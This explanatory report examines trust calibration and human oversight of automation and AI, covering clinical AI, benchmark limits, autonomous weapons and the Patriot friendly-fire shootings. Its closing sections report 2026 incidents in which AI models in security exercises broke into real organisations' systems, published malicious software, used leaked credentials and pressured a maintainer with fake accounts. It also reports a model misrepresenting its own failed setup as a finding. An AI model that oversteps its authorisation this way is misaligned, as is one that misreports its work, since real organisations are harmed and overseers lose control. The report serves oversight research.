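# Trust calibration in human-AI teams: how gaps in understanding create the need for oversight

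## Trust, reliance and oversight in teams of people and machines

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to what the machine can do in the current conditions. Research on it began in the 1980s with automated control systems and computerised decision aids, and now extends to AI systems that advise doctors, police officers and investors. People who work with such a system use test results, their own experience of it and their knowledge of the task to judge when to rely on it. Any of these can mislead them, and human oversight exists partly to catch the mistakes that result.

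*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes software used in sixteen primary care clinics in and around Nairobi in mid-2024. Clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, could press a button in a patient's electronic record to send the notes, stripped of identifying details, to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model. The software then displayed the model's suggestions on diagnosis, tests and treatment. The officer could take or ignore the advice and kept full authority over the decision.

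There were good reasons to take it. Advanced language models had often matched or beaten clinicians on medical examinations and written case studies, and the clinics' own medical team had tested the tool locally. But nobody had trained the model specifically on Kenyan patient data, and one of its errors was to flag a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal in a city about 1,800 metres above sea level, where thinner air makes such a reading unremarkable. Examination scores are also little help in judging advice about a particular patient. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) point out in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* that a user who knows a system was right on 99% of its test cases still cannot tell whether the present case is the one in a hundred it gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. So the officer has to decide with each patient whether to rely on the tool.

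### Trust and reliance

People use "trust" and "reliance" almost interchangeably in everyday English. The usual starting point for separating them is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both uncertainty and vulnerability matter. If the officer could instantly check every suggestion against a known answer, she would not need to trust the aid, and if a wrong suggestion could do no harm, she would risk nothing by trusting it.

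Reliance is observable behaviour in which a person follows a machine's output or leaves a task to it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this model. Workload, self-confidence and shortage of time affect the later steps, so people can trust a machine without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it.

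One student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) relied on AI without trusting it. The student thought AI "terrible at math" but used it for coursework anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Lee and See describe trust without reliance in operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. In the Nairobi clinics, that would be an officer who thinks well of the aid but never presses the button because the waiting room is full. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on AI systems that explain their outputs, draws the practical consequence that researchers cannot establish reliance from a questionnaire about trust, or trust from a log of what people followed.

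Some philosophers doubt that trust is the right word for machines. People rely on a boat to stay afloat, but it sounds odd to say they trust it. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as much as on one another, but no such agreement about trust. The dispute doesn't need to be settled here, because an expectation can be accurate or inaccurate whether it concerns a person or a machine.

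Lee and See also sort the grounds for the expectation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, such as its examination scores or last week's advice. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Trust that rests on a single ground tends to be fragile. An officer who knows only the aid's track record has little reason to keep trusting it after a bad week. An officer who also understands why it errs on local norms can discount those errors and still trust its other advice.

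### Appropriate reliance, misuse and disuse

More trust or reliance is not a goal in itself. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, recommend that research aim for clinicians to accept AI advice only when trust in it is warranted, rather than aim to raise acceptance across the board. This is usually called appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following a machine that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right.

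Much recent work uses a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) trace through the literature in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. It requires a person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Suppose an aid is right 95 times in 100 and an officer accepts all of its advice. Judged case by case, she relied on it appropriately 95 times, but under the stricter definition she never did, because she would have accepted the advice whether or not it was correct.

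Older research on automation describes the same errors in terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can bias people's decisions or lead them to monitor the automation poorly. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene while a malfunctioning navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours and run aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also define abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how the people left in it will perform. Abuse can push operators into misuse or disuse, so operators are not always at fault when they rely on automation too much or too little.

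Reliance can be judged appropriate only if there is a right answer to compare the advice with. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail who asks an AI tool for directions as a storm comes in. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. Whether he relied on the tool appropriately depends on what question it was supposed to answer. Benk and Sokol argue that in many real decisions the goals and options are similarly unsettled, and that calibrating trust does not settle them. Their objection seems right for such decisions, but many others have a right answer that someone can find, such as whether a reading is abnormal or a dose is safe for a child.

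*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee report, much of it about military teams, notes that leaving a task to a machine that does it worse than a person would can still make sense, because it frees the person for something more important. Scoring reliance one output at a time leaves out this benefit.

### Trust calibration

The psychologist Bonnie Muir applied the word calibration to trust in machines in 1987. In a passage that Cancro and colleagues quote, she wrote that a human supervisor must learn to match his trust to the machine's trustworthiness, and then use the machine accordingly. Lee and See draw this as a graph, with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. The two match on the diagonal. The area above the diagonal represents overtrust, which leads to misuse, and the area below it represents distrust, which leads to disuse.

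A person's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in most cases, so Lee and See add two finer properties. Resolution is how sharply trust changes as capability changes. If a new model raised the accuracy of the clinics' aid from 60% to 95%, an officer whose trust barely changed would have poor resolution.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the machine, or to a particular time and situation. Suppose the aid is right for 95% of adults and 70% of small children, and four patients in five are adults. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. An officer who expects 90% accuracy for every patient is right on average, but she trusts the aid slightly too little with adults and far too much with small children. Trust should also vary with the situation. A warning about a 95% oxygen reading deserves more weight at sea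 level than at Nairobi's altitude.

Researchers do not all use the term in Lee and See's sense. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. It cites an early study that defined trust calibration as the relation between users' reliance and a system's reliability. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, but this definition is based on behaviour, so the student at 2 AM would count as trusting a tool that he or she openly distrusts.

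### Statistical calibration

Engineers also use "calibration" in a statistical sense. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to an output, which is the system's estimate of the probability that the output is correct. The scores are statistically calibrated if they match how often the outputs are correct, so that 80% of outputs with a score of 80% are correct. In symbols, P(correct | score = p) = p for every score p that the system gives.

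Statistical calibration is a property of the machine's scores, while trust calibration is a property of the person, and neither guarantees the other. An officer may ignore perfectly accurate scores. She may also work well with badly calibrated ones, once she has learned that this system is right about three times in four when it reports 95%. Good statistical calibration can also be close to useless for choosing between cases. If a machine is right 80% of the time and gives every output a score of 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user tell which 20% of outputs are wrong.

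The calibration of confidence scores also depends on the mix of cases, so scores that matched the observed frequencies in testing may not match them in the clinic. Cancro and colleagues call a high confidence score useless when the case was probably unlike anything in the machine's training data.

### Approving outputs and monitoring a system

Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation becomes impractical. Misplaced trust therefore removes supervision where it is needed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. They consider an overseer effective at reducing risk only if four conditions are met. The person must have the power to change what happens, which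 a broken stop button does not provide. They must know enough about the situation to see a risk coming and to know which action would avert it. They must have enough control over their own conduct to carry out that action, which includes staying attentive through dull hours. And they must want to reduce the risk. Poor trust calibration mostly affects the second condition, knowledge. An officer who has full power to overrule the aid will not do so if she has no idea that its advice on children is weak.

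The common phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" blur different relations between overseers and the system. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test of whether the process yields a decision when the person does nothing. The person is a gate if it does not, and a switch if the process runs by default but the person can stop or change it. A system that waits for human approval and one that gives a human a short time to veto seem close on a scale of automation, but if the human does not respond, only the second system acts.

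The Nairobi officer is a gate by this test, because no treatment follows from the aid's text until she decides on one. A pharmacist who can halt an automatic dispensing machine would be a switch. Baum and Laux say a switch can make corrections at different times. A monitor can intervene live, a reviewer can read a week of logs and adjust the system for the following week, and a manager can set limits in advance on what the system may do.

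Baum and Laux place oversight proper with the switch, even though a gate lets nothing past without a human decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts their scheme, explains that a person who routinely approves every output supplies no oversight at all. An officer at a gate can still be a real check on the aid if she examines the patient and forms her own view before reading its text. If her view of the patient comes from the text, she is hardly a check in either position.

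Forms of oversight also differ in their practical limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control. It says that this approval becomes rubber-stamping as volume grows, and that monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. It treats approval of every action as inherently impossible for AI agents that plan and act through a long task.

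### Environment, machine behaviour and human understanding

Gaps in trust calibration come from mismatches among the actual environment, the machine's behaviour in it, and the person's understanding of both.

The machine's behaviour can be wrong for the environment. In the oxygen warning, for example, the aid applied a standard that did not hold at Nairobi's altitude. Somebody has to notice and correct the output, and the machine's confidence score may not help, because it comes from the same model that made the error.

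The person can misunderstand the machine. An officer might assume that the aid takes account of which drugs the clinic stocks, when nobody has given it that information. Even if nothing has gone wrong yet, she does not know which suggestions to check. An overseer therefore needs to find out how the machine behaves over many cases and tell the people who use it.

The person can also misunderstand the environment when the machine has it right. In one Nairobi consultation, the officer had recorded only a cold. The aid found signs of anaemia in the patient's blood results, and the officer then added these signs to the notes. If the officer had overruled the aid, human control would have made the outcome worse. The National Academies committee describes a related difficulty in which people distrust an AI system because it acts on a wider range of information than they can see. In these cases,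 an overseer has to settle the disagreement without assuming that the person is right.

A mismatch is hardest to catch when the person and the machine make the same error. An officer newly arrived from the coast might, like the aid, take 95% for a warning sign. The National Academies report cites an analysis by Chiou and Lee, according to which calibrating trust makes no difference when a person and a machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, because the person's own judgement is no better where the machine's output is wrong. The correction has to come from someone with other evidence, such as a colleague who knows the local norms or a reviewer who can see what happened to the patients.

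## Why test results do not settle how a machine will behave in use

Most people first learn how good a machine is from the percentage of test cases it got right. Even an accurate percentage can mislead them about how the machine will perform in use, because it depends on which cases the testers chose as well as on the machine.

### Accuracy as an average

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an ambulance service uses a machine to sort recorded emergency calls into urgent and non-urgent. The machine is right on 98% of clear recordings and 70% of noisy ones. To get its overall accuracy, testers multiply each kind's share of the cases by the accuracy on that kind, and add up the results:

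accuracy = Σ (share of cases of kind k × accuracy on kind k)

The machine is right on 98% of clear recordings and 70% of noisy ones. In the test, 5% of the recordings were noisy, so its accuracy was 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%. In service, many callers ring from roadsides and crowded rooms, and 40% of the recordings are noisy, so its accuracy falls to 0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 70% = 86.8%. The machine has not changed, but its error rate has nearly quadrupled, from 3.4% to 13.2%, and about nine in ten of its errors are now on noisy calls.

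If the testers publish the 98% and the 70% separately, the service can put its own mix into the formula, but this helps only if the testers had enough cases of each kind. A test of 1,000 recordings would contain 50 noisy ones, and a result of 70% on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about one point for the overall 96.6%. The service would therefore have only a very rough estimate of accuracy on noisy recordings, which is the figure it most needs.

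Testers also have to think of the kinds of recording on which accuracy might differ. If they never noted how noisy each recording was, they could not calculate the 70% accuracy on noisy ones. Even that figure may be an average over recordings with traffic, wind or a crying child, with a different accuracy for each.

### Distribution shift

Engineers call it a distribution shift when the cases in deployment differ from the cases in testing. They distinguish several types by what changes. In the usual notation, x is the input (here the recording) and y is the correct answer (urgent or not).

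The extra noise on the ambulance line is a covariate shift. It changes the mix of inputs, P(x), but not the correct answer for any given input, P(y | x), so a heart attack is just as urgent when the line is bad.

In a label shift, the mix of correct answers, P(y), changes, while the distribution of cases for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose another machine flags 90% of urgent calls and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The testers gave it 1,000 calls, half of them urgent, so that they would have plenty of both kinds. It raised 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 90% of its flags were right. In service, only 5% of calls are urgent. Out of 1,000 calls, the machine now raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its flags are right. Its overall accuracy is 90% in both settings, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would miss the rise in false alarms that the dispatchers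 see.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input calls for a different answer. For example, the blood oxygen reading of 95% in the Nairobi clinics would be more concerning at sea level than at 1,800 metres. Concept shift can also happen over time in one place. If the ambulance service changes its rules on which calls count as urgent, the machine will keep applying the old rules. Retesting it on the old recordings and answers would show no drop in performance.

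The service can often correct the test figures for a covariate or label shift by counting how the mix of cases has changed. Counting doesn't help with a concept shift, so someone who knows the current right answers has to mark a new set of cases. All of these shifts can occur at once in a real deployment.

### Shortcuts

A model learns whatever patterns in its training data predict the right answer, whether or not they are relevant to the task. If most of the urgent calls in the ambulance service's archive came through one old switchboard that left a faint hum on the line, a model could learn to treat the hum as a sign of urgency. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

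The standard test will not expose the model's reliance on the hum. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data before training and test the model on it, which guards against a model that has merely memorised individual recordings. But the hum accompanies urgent calls in the set-aside recordings just as it does in the rest, so the model scores well. The score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on more calls from that archive. When the service then replaces the switchboard, the model starts to miss emergencies that any listener would recognise.

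Testers can catch the shortcut by using recordings from somewhere else, such as another city's service, or by adding the hum to routine calls they already have and checking whether the model's answers change.

Current language models show similar behaviour when questions are altered. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of wrong answers from 18 models. In about 8% of them, the model had answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, some models gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the testers had changed its key condition. On the original riddle, recalling the answer and working it out produce the same response, so a test that used only the original could not distinguish between them. The 8% is approximate because another AI model sorted the errors into types.

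### Too many situations to test

Testing more widely works for simple machines, because testers can cover their whole range. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold. The paper, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government, is mainly about machines that combine many sensors, keep a running model of their surroundings and work out their own courses of action. What these machines do depends on the combination of current inputs, memory, mission and available actions. Thirty yes-or-no conditions already allow more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to test at one per second.

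Sparrow and colleagues conclude that nobody can test even a representative sample of the combinations of circumstances an autonomous machine may meet. Pollsters can describe millions of voters after questioning a thousand because they know roughly who the voters are. Nobody knows in advance how often a machine will meet each combination, even when no enemy is trying to create difficult ones, so testers cannot choose a representative sample. These machines can also respond very differently to slightly different inputs, so good behaviour in one situation is weak evidence of good behaviour in a similar one.

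A random sample of last month's ambulance calls will represent that month, but it will still contain few or none of the rare calls on which an error would be worst. If a machine passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases, they would need about three million tests in a row without a failure, all drawn at random from the mix of cases the machine will handle in use.

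Memory makes test results even less conclusive, because a machine can respond differently to the same input depending on what came before it. If the machine keeps learning after its release, testers cannot easily predict even which states it might reach. A large fleet does not spread risk the way a large staff does, because machines that share a design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once.

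Adding a person adds to the problem, because the team's results depend on how the person and the machine interact. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, describes software for reading medical images that helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are taking part in an experiment. If so, the experiments tested the software fairly, but with doctors who were not working as they normally did.

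### High scores and weak spots in current models

Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for weak spots in language models, which now do extremely well on many tests. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four versions, which differ only in details such as names, order or layout. The team asked each model every question six times and estimated how often it would get a whole family right, which meant answering each of the four versions correctly in four out of four attempts.

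The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which requires all sixteen answers to be correct, they averaged 85.8%. The table shows results for five of the 18 models, and its last two columns show scores on the strict measure for different kinds of question.

| Model | Single try | All sixteen correct | Maths and symbols, all sixteen | Vision, all sixteen |
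|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Some of the drop occurs because a model has sixteen chances to fail instead of one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, a single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give sixteen correct answers in a row about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). The measured figure is 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

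The bunches of errors are mostly hard for users to find, so bunching helps them less than it could. When one of the twelve best models made errors on a family of questions, they usually fell on just one of its four versions, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Someone who gets right answers to three versions of a question has therefore learned less about the next version than they might think. A second model may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version in one family about spatial relations. The user's own sense of difficulty is also a poor guide, because people did best on questions about pictures and the models did worst on them.

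A score also applies only to the configuration of the model that was tested. Many models can use more or less computation for reasoning before they answer. When the team turned this setting down from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score on maths and symbols fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision hardly changed. A company that tests a model on the high setting and then uses the cheaper low setting has not tested the system its staff rely on. The model behind a name can also change. Google retired one of the models the team had used to select questions, and requests for that model were already going to its successor before the final evaluation.

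These results do not give an error rate for everyday use, because the team kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. The exam therefore deliberately overrepresents weak spots. Because accuracy is an average over the questions asked, a score on this mix is no better a guide to ordinary work than an inflated score would be. But most of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the questions were not chosen to defeat them in particular. The study also does not establish that people are more consistent than the models, because the human volunteers answered only one version of each question, once. They were right 90.8% of the time.

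A model's overall test score can hide a weakness in one area. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The gaps are small, but a firm that chose a programming assistant by overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

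A model can also rank at the top of the index without being able to do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead the index.

An earlier round with older models offers some clues to why benchmark results differ from performance at work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.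 A benchmark can easily miss a mistake like that because benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Such tasks then make up a larger share of the test than of the job, just as clear recordings did on the ambulance line.

Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, and they too were selected. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks are harder. The two rounds are good evidence that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer would accept from a person. They don't show how well a model would do in a hospital or a law firm.

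### Knowing what a machine will do and knowing why

A long record of watching a machine at work might earn more of a user's trust than test scores, which carry over imperfectly, but it also comes from particular conditions. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, use this point in an argument about autonomous weapons, by which they mean machines that can select and attack targets without a human operator and adapt their plans as circumstances change.

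Roff and Danks distinguish two kinds of trust. One rests on predictability and reliability, and it suits any artefact. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) repeats their example of someone who trusts a car to start in the morning without knowing how it works inside. The other kind rests on an understanding of what the trusted party values, believes and is disposed to do. In the slides of a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks describe the difference as knowing what the trustee will do and knowing why. Knowing what it will do is enough in familiar conditions, but in new ones there is no record to consult, so people have to work out the likely behaviour from the reasons behind it.

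Soldiers need only reliability from a rifle or a truck, but they need to understand one another, because battle changes quickly and training cannot include every situation. An autonomous weapon adapts, so soldiers cannot predict its actions as they would a truck's, and they rarely know why it acts as it does. Roff and Danks conclude that, under the military's practices at the time, soldiers had no way to develop the trust that such a weapon requires. The slides add the paradox that giving a weapon more autonomy leads to less trust in it.

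The core of this seems right, and the formula for accuracy shows why. A track record gives accuracies only for the kinds of case that have already come up, and reweighting those figures cannot give the accuracy for a new kind. A dispatcher who knows that noise confuses the ambulance machine can predict trouble on the first day of a street festival, before there is any record of festivals, but could not predict it from the machine's 96.6% accuracy alone.

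Understanding how a system works can also reveal something its tests never measured. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its ethics, and describes a hypothetical weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles without taking into account whether civilians are nearby. The weapon could excel on every test that counted only vehicles.

The argument has weaker parts. Conditions do not divide neatly into familiar and new, since every case differs from earlier ones in some way. Only the differences that affect the machine matter, and a person needs some idea of how it works to pick them out. But the dispatcher's knowledge about noise is mechanical and has little to do with values or beliefs. Knowing a system's goal may not help much with errors of perception. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, about three-quarters of the wrong answers came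 from misreading a picture. A user could know exactly what the model was meant to count and still not expect it to miss a mug hidden behind another.

People may also think they understand a machine when they don't. Roff and Danks acknowledge that human notions of reasons, beliefs and desires need not apply to an autonomous weapon, particularly one that learns. A soldier who explains its behaviour in those terms might confidently trust it in a new situation and be wrong. If he had only its track record to go on, he would not have been tempted to extend his trust so far.

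Their proposed remedies also make the two kinds of trust harder to separate. They suggest a specialist handler for each weapon, like the handlers of military animals, along with joint training in low-stakes missions and a development process that gives everyone a better understanding of the weapon. A dog handler learns the dog's dispositions largely by watching it in many situations. Similarly, people who have seen a machine act in enough different situations can get a fair idea of why it acts as it does.

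### Testing and monitoring in place of understanding

Engineers have long had to approve machines they could not test completely, and their practice suggests a reply to Roff and Danks. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the US military fields systems containing explosive materials after analysts have put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million. Testing cannot confirm a chance that small, so the analysts use all the available evidence to argue that the system is safe enough. Tate recommends the same approach for AI. It is usually called an assurance case, which is a set of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Approval then covers only specified conditions. For the ambulance machine, the case might include results at each noise level, from several switchboards and on altered recordings, and the approval might exclude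 very noisy calls.

On this view, a machine can be fit for some conditions but not others. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* similarly argues that unreliability limits how, when and where such weapons may be used, but that it does not justify a blanket conclusion about them.

Monitoring after release extends the record to new conditions once someone has checked how the machine performed in them. *Principles into Practice*, a resource on military ethics, notes that the British defence rules known as JSP 936 require continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their lives. The ambulance service could detect its covariate shift by counting noisy recordings, even before anyone checked the machine's answers. A concept shift would not show up in that count, so people would need to compare the machine's answers with the current rules.

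How far monitoring a machine in use can replace understanding it depends mostly on how much harm the first failures do. An ambulance service that also has people listening to calls can discover that the machine struggles with wind noise, and correct for it, at little risk to anyone. A military unit relying on monitoring would discover that its weapon mistakes buses for troop carriers only after a strike on a bus. Monitoring also works only if errors occur often enough for someone to notice and conditions stay stable long enough for a correction to help. Broad testing, meanwhile, assumes that a machine behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which is doubtful for AI models that can recognise a test.

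Sparrow and colleagues reject "black box" testing, in which testers see only inputs and outputs, as a sufficient basis for relying on an autonomous system. They cite two accidents in which Tesla cars on autopilot drove into stationary fire engines at 60 miles an hour. From the outside, a crash like that could be the result of a hardware fault, a software defect or a deliberate design choice. A fault in a machine's decision-making may also lie in what it perceived, how it reasoned about that or which action it selected. Testers need to see inside the system because they have to identify the cause before they can fix the problem or predict where it will appear next.

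The reply therefore relies on specialists, instead of the soldier or the dispatcher, to do much of the work of understanding the machine and to tell users the limits on where it may be used. This division of labour is sensible, and most people rely on it to use medicines and aircraft. But the soldier or the dispatcher must still recognise when they have gone outside the limits, perhaps in the middle of a noisy call.

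## When people and machines understand the situation differently

A machine operating outside its limits often gives no sign of it, and may report a clear but wrong reading of its surroundings. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American crews of the Patriot air defence system had to judge such readings quickly, and three airmen on their own side died when Patriots fired on friendly aircraft. In 2026, AI agents being tested in security exercises attacked real organisations while describing them as part of the exercise. The agents sometimes continued even when they had accurate information, whereas such information would almost certainly have stopped the Patriot crews from firing.

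### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them partly by how they fly, and can recommend firing or fire by itself. On 23 March 2003, the software of a Patriot battery in Kuwait misclassified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both men on board.

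The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered the many types in use around the world instead of the specific threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's flight path fitted them. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of how to recognise a false alarm.

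The crew also had little to check the classification against. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the full picture of the airspace that better-connected units had. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

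In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2003. It counted nine engagements with ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties over the same period, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. At that ratio, even a very rare error matters. If the software misidentified, say, one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up, but the crews of 2003 mostly had friendly aircraft overhead. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

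John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootings for the US Army, recounts that the general in charge of the Army's air defence school complained of "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley assigns much of the responsibility to people above the crews. Operational tests had shown years earlier that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the developers did not fully fix the fault, and the Army did not warn crews about it through training or procedures. The crews' trust was reasonable given what their instructors had taught them, but it was badly calibrated to the machine.

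### Security exercises on the real internet

The AI incidents also began with people misunderstanding the conditions in which a machine was working. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each took place in an exercise that asked a model to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet, although Anthropic thought they were sealed off and the instructions told the models that they had no internet access. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to touch.

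Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers install code from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software. The model then used one firm's leaked credentials to enter a live database. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into the systems of unrelated organisations.

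Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the target as a real company. But because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target, the model wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise and that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

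In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

Whoever set up the exercises could have caught the mistake by checking for an open connection, and anyone watching the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours, could have seen signs of real companies. Instead, Anthropic found the first three incidents afterwards by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which came to light in August while staff were gathering transcripts for an outside investigation.

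Anthropic also misjudged why the models had acted as they did. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them.

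One experiment cast serious doubt on the earlier account. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results it had received from outside systems during the incident, one result at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence that way after only 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task changed how it did so. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

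The research model stopped after the name of a real company gave it evidence of its mistake, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When its instructions said it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target. The design of the exercise was therefore part of the problem, because it gave the model a task it could no longer complete and no way to hand it back.

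### When correcting the mistake is not enough

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

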